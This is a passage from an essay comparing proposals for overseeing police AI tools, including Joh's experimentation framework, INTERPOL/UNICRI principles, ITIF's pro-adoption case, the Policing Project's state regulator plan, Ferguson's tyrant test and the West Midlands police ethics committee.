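In medical research, the first stage is enforced by an institutional review board, a committee that must approve most US research on human subjects before it begins. In 2022 Joh wrote that the technical aspects of these boards needn't apply directly to policing, which is reasonable because a hospital's paperwork would suit a police department badly. But the 2025 piece doesn't name a substitute. It calls for "reviewed protocols" without specifying who reviews them, who can refuse permission, or what happens to a department that skips the process. Without those rules, a police chief could approve his own purchase, set a vague goal and declare that the department had met it.

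Inspectors general are the obvious candidates to review these experiments because they evaluated the programs in Joh's three cases. But she points out that not every city has an inspector general, and that those offices aren't responsible for evaluating every experiment. Their reviews also came late. The Los Angeles review came eight years after LASER began, and Chicago's inspector general published the report on the Strategic Subject List after the police had dropped the list. The ShotSpotter report made no recommendations. Auditing a program afterward is useful, but it is a different job from deciding whether the program should start.

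The law professor Jessica Eaglin reviewed the 2025 piece for Jotwell, an online journal in which scholars recommend recent work they admire. She called it a "must-read" and liked the question of what changes when lawyers treat a police tool as science rather than technology. But she was "not convinced" that a framework from bioethics would change how police departments behave, particularly towards black and brown communities. She wrote that science has a long history as a tool of subordination, and that bioethical rules often exist because researchers abused marginalized people.

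The Tuskegee syphilis study supports her doubt, since the government health officials who ran it considered it research. Calling a police program an experiment won't protect anyone by itself. Review boards can protect research subjects because they can refuse to let a study begin, and Joh's proposal doesn't yet give anyone that power over a police department.

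## Other answers and where they part from Joh

Joh doesn't settle who could stop a police department from trying out a bad tool. Other writers on police AI give answers ranging from the police chief's own conscience to a state regulator with subpoena powers.

### Guidance that police adopt for themselves

A police chief who is meeting with a vendor this month can't wait for the legislature to act, but can use voluntary guidance now. Officers may also take rules from their own profession more seriously than rules from its critics.

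The Future Policing Institute, led by a former California police chief, has written principles for police use of AI. According to HSToday's *Future Policing Institute Releases Guiding Principles for AI in Law Enforcement*, they extend the existing Law Enforcement Code of Ethics to AI, so departments don't have to invent new ethics. Under these principles, departments should audit their tools for bias, publish plain-language information about them, and talk to residents before deployment. The institute wanted a professional standard in place before courts, advocacy groups or legislators wrote their own, though its principles don't replace local law.

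INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) are for police worldwide. INTERPOL is the international police organisation and UNICRI is a United Nations crime research institute. Their five core principles are lawfulness, minimization of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance, which could apply to almost any public body. The guidance is much better when it gets to an example, in which a police unit wants software that scans seized devices for evidence of child sexual abuse:

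1. The unit works out whose rights the software affects. These people include the suspect, everyone the suspect exchanged messages with, and the victims.
2. It looks for a legal basis, and doesn't buy the software if the law provides no clear one.
3. It checks that its goal is legitimate. Protecting children is, but using the software "purely to test it in the field" is not.
4. It asks whether the scanning is necessary, and stops once the investigation closes.
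5. It weighs the intrusion against the goal, and chooses a less intrusive product if there is one.

This guidance meets the first of Joh's two conditions, that it should fit police work, but not the second, that it should fit American policing. An American department that followed it exactly might find it stricter than expected. Many states have no law on most of these tools, so a department there could get stuck at the second step, though it would face no consequences for skipping it.

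The Future Policing Institute comes closer to meeting both conditions. But HSToday's summary describes bias as something AI systems inherit from their training data. Joh's American condition is mostly about residents who have reason to distrust the police, and better data wouldn't remove that reason.

The institute's firmest rule is that trained professionals must make the decisions about arrests and the use of force. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, a 2026 essay for the Stanford Law Review, recounts the case of Angela Lipps. Officers arrested her at home in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after face recognition software picked her out. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. The institute's rule wouldn't have helped her, because people did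 formally make the decisions to arrest and charge her. A more useful rule would specify what people have to check before making those decisions, starting with where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

### The cost of waiting

*Police Tech*, a 2023 report from ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, argues that caution about police technology also harms people. Police have often been slow to adopt useful technology. A presidential commission complained in 1967 that more departments could have had modern equipment 30 or 40 years earlier. ITIF thinks wider adoption would help police solve more crimes and save lives, and that many critics offer no remedy except a ban.

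Its best example is gunshot detection in Oakland, California. In 2020 ShotSpotter alerted the city's police to more than 6,000 gunshots, 91% of which nobody had called in. The incidents left 101 surviving victims, and ITIF reports that medical help reached them faster because of the alerts. But the 91% figure covers all the gunshots, and people are presumably more likely to call the police when somebody has been hit, so we can't infer from it how many of the 101 would have gone without help if there had been no alerts.

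Even so, ITIF has found a benefit that Joh leaves out when she judges ShotSpotter by its effect on gun violence. Getting an ambulance to a wounded person sooner is valuable even if the number of shootings stays the same, and a city could reasonably buy the sensors for that reason alone.

ITIF also accepts more regulation than its enthusiasm suggests. It wants the Justice Department to test tools that may be biased, states to pass transparency requirements, and police departments to run pilot studies. It concedes that research on predictive policing has found mixed results, and that most of the positive results came from software that forecasts places rather than people.

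ITIF and Joh disagree mainly about timing. ITIF would speed up testing and deployment while officials write the rules, whereas Joh wants a review before the first live test. Chicago's heat list showed that a pilot study is a weak safeguard unless somebody has to act on the result.

INTERPOL and UNICRI are stricter about field tests than either of them, at least when a test intrudes on people's rights. They want rigorous scientific testing before deployment. But Joh is right to leave room for some live trials, because laboratory tests can't show what a tired detective will do with a list of possible matches.

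### A state regulator

The Policing Project has written ten provisions for departmental AI policies, on subjects such as transparency, data sharing and auditing. It says every agency "should consider" them, so a chief who considers and rejects them has still complied.

The Policing Project's plan for state legislation, *Our Framework*, is far more ambitious. It would make it unlawful for police to use a covered AI system without authorization. It covers tools that can affect people's rights or safety, including those that identify people, predict crime or analyse evidence, even if a private company or a homeowners' association owns the system. Scheduling software and similar tools would be exempt.

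Before approval, a department would have to state what the tool is for, show that it is fit for that purpose, and set out the expected benefits and costs. It would have up to a year to assess tools it already uses. Police would also have to tell anyone they arrested which covered systems they had used in the investigation, even if prosecutors never brought a case. Someone in Robert Williams's position would learn about the face recognition search without having to sue.

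A new state authority, or an existing body such as the attorney general's office, would enforce all this. The members of a new authority would include the attorney general, the head of the state police, the public defender and civil rights groups, or their representatives. The authority could investigate complaints, subpoena records, issue binding orders, suspend a tool and fine a department. Individual officers could be fined for using a system for personal purposes. Outside auditors would routinely check the systems and publish their findings.

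Joh leaves open what should happen when a second city wants the same tool. Under this plan, a department could get a waiver if its tool closely resembled one the authority had already approved in design, intended use and conditions of deployment. That seems sensible, although vendors will argue that every new deployment qualifies. A department could also get a waiver if the assessment would be an "insurmountable impediment" to critical operations, and I expect police lawyers to invoke that exception often.

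The rule for halting a tool has a bigger loophole. The authority must make departments halt a tool when monitoring shows that the benefits don't justify the costs. LASER might have kept running under this rule too, because its data were too poor to show that.

Certification would require less from legislatures. In a 2022 article, "Policing Police Tech: A Soft Law Solution", Barry Friedman, who founded the Policing Project, and his co-authors proposed that an independent body evaluate policing products. The state plan gives private certifiers a smaller role. The authority could accredit firms to check how departments handle data, and certified firms could carry out the audits. Certification would help a department with five officers and no technical staff, but a certifier that depends on police or vendors for its income has a reason to be lenient.

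### Assuming the worst

Ferguson (2021), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, starts by assuming that the government will abuse any new surveillance power. He thinks audits and use policies are necessary but too weak, because "rules without remedies offer only paper promises". A technology passes his test only if its supporters can show that enough people outside the police have the power to restrain its use.

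Legislators would have to authorize each technology in advance, and people could sue over violations. Police would generally need a warrant based on probable cause to use a tool in an investigation. For face recognition, Ferguson suggests a stricter rule modelled on wiretap law. A judge could approve a search only for a serious violent felony and only after other methods had failed, so the bank fraud in the Lipps case wouldn't qualify.

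Cameras and licence plate readers collect data on everyone, so police can't have probable cause for each person they record. Ferguson would instead require a warrant when officers search the stored data. This works for a detective looking for a getaway car, but a gunshot alert is useless if officers have to get a warrant first, and the requirement would probably rule out Chicago's heat list.

Ferguson concedes that his test would slow innovation, that opponents would use lawsuits to block tools, and that involving ordinary citizens would cause delay and inconsistency. He accepts these drawbacks. People who want to abolish police surveillance would instead object that his test still leaves the police with the technology.

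Vagle adds that AI can help police avoid blame, which is a further reason for distrust. Officers often can't see how a system reaches its results, and people tend to trust automated systems even when other evidence contradicts them. When something goes wrong, the department can blame the software. After the Lipps arrest, police in West Fargo admitted "a few errors" and mentioned a partner agency's use of AI, but didn't apologise to her.

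The software's secrecy explains less of this case than Vagle suggests. He acknowledges that basic police work would have shown that Lipps had been in Tennessee, and nobody needed the source code for that. His point about deference to machines is stronger, and it is a problem for any proposal that relies on an officer to catch the software's mistakes.

### Vague principles or missing enforcement

In her 2022 essay, Joh treats the generality of AI principles as the main problem, while Ferguson worries more about remedies. The ethics committee at West Midlands Police in England is a useful test because it had general principles and no power to enforce them.

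The committee has advised the force since 2019 on software built by the force's own data scientists. It borrowed much of its terms of reference from a committee that advises Britain's national statistician. It can recommend that the force approve, change or reject a project, but the chief constable decides. It can't demand information, start an investigation or insist that anyone follow its advice, as Oswald (2022) explains in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*.

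The committee still made a difference. Oswald examined the 18 projects it reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020. One was a national model meant to predict who would commit serious violence. Its precision was 38% at best, so at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged would have been flagged wrongly. The committee advised against going ahead. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) report in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* that the project stopped, partly because of the committee's concerns, and that the code turned out to contain an error.

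The 2024 study drew on 26 interviews with committee members, police and data staff, and community representatives. One police interviewee couldn't immediately recall ignoring a recommendation. Another complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for permission that the committee had no authority to give. Some committee members were less impressed, and one said that the data scientists' revisions didn't always fix the problem.

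Nobody can say how often the force followed the committee's advice, because the minutes don't show it. The committee also had no clear procedure for reviewing projects once they were in use, which is when they can hurt people. Oswald chairs the committee and led both studies, and she admits that critics could consider her too supportive of it. But the police interviewees had no obvious reason to exaggerate its influence.

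This evidence complicates Joh's argument. The committee's principles were broad, but its members asked specific questions, such as whether a model's data could indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity, and the data scientists then checked. Knowledgeable people reviewing a real project can make up for much of the vagueness in a set of principles, if the police want to listen.

The AI ethics board of Axon, which makes body cameras, could embarrass the company but couldn't stop it from announcing a product. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers as a response to school shootings, although a majority of the board had recently advised against even a limited trial. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

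### Who should review

Reviewers also need technical knowledge, because a committee that didn't understand precision might have approved the violence model. But specialists can leave other members with little say. Oswald and colleagues found that members without technical training relied on those who had it, and that community representatives feared they wouldn't know enough to contribute.

An American city would have difficulty copying the committee. In the West Midlands, the people who built the software attended the meetings and could run another test when someone asked, but an American reviewer would usually have to get answers from a vendor. The Policing Project would make this possible through subpoenas and purchasing rules that require vendors to hand over test results. Its regulator, though, would be much further from the neighbourhood where police use the tool, and Ferguson has a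 point in wanting residents to have some power of their own.

### Tools that no review should approve

Joh's framework applies to unproven technology. If a face recognition system worked perfectly on everyone, and police used it to identify each person at a protest, it would no longer be an experiment in her sense, and her three stages would hardly apply to it. Ferguson considers a system that works that well more dangerous, because it gives the police more power.

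The same disagreement comes up over searching a suspect's phone. INTERPOL and UNICRI would allow software to scan it if the police unit had worked through the five steps. The Policing Project would require a warrant, and would ban outright only intrusive uses with no legitimate police purpose, such as inferring someone's religion. Ferguson suggests that legislators could put private documents on phones and home computers off limits even with a warrant. His inspiration is *Entick v. Carrington*, a 1765 English case in which the judge condemned a search of a government critic's papers.

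Taken literally, Ferguson's suggestion would protect the phone of a suspected child abuser, which few legislatures would accept. He admits that it is difficult to decide where to draw the lines. But he is right that some objections to surveillance don't depend on whether the technology works, so a trial can't resolve them.
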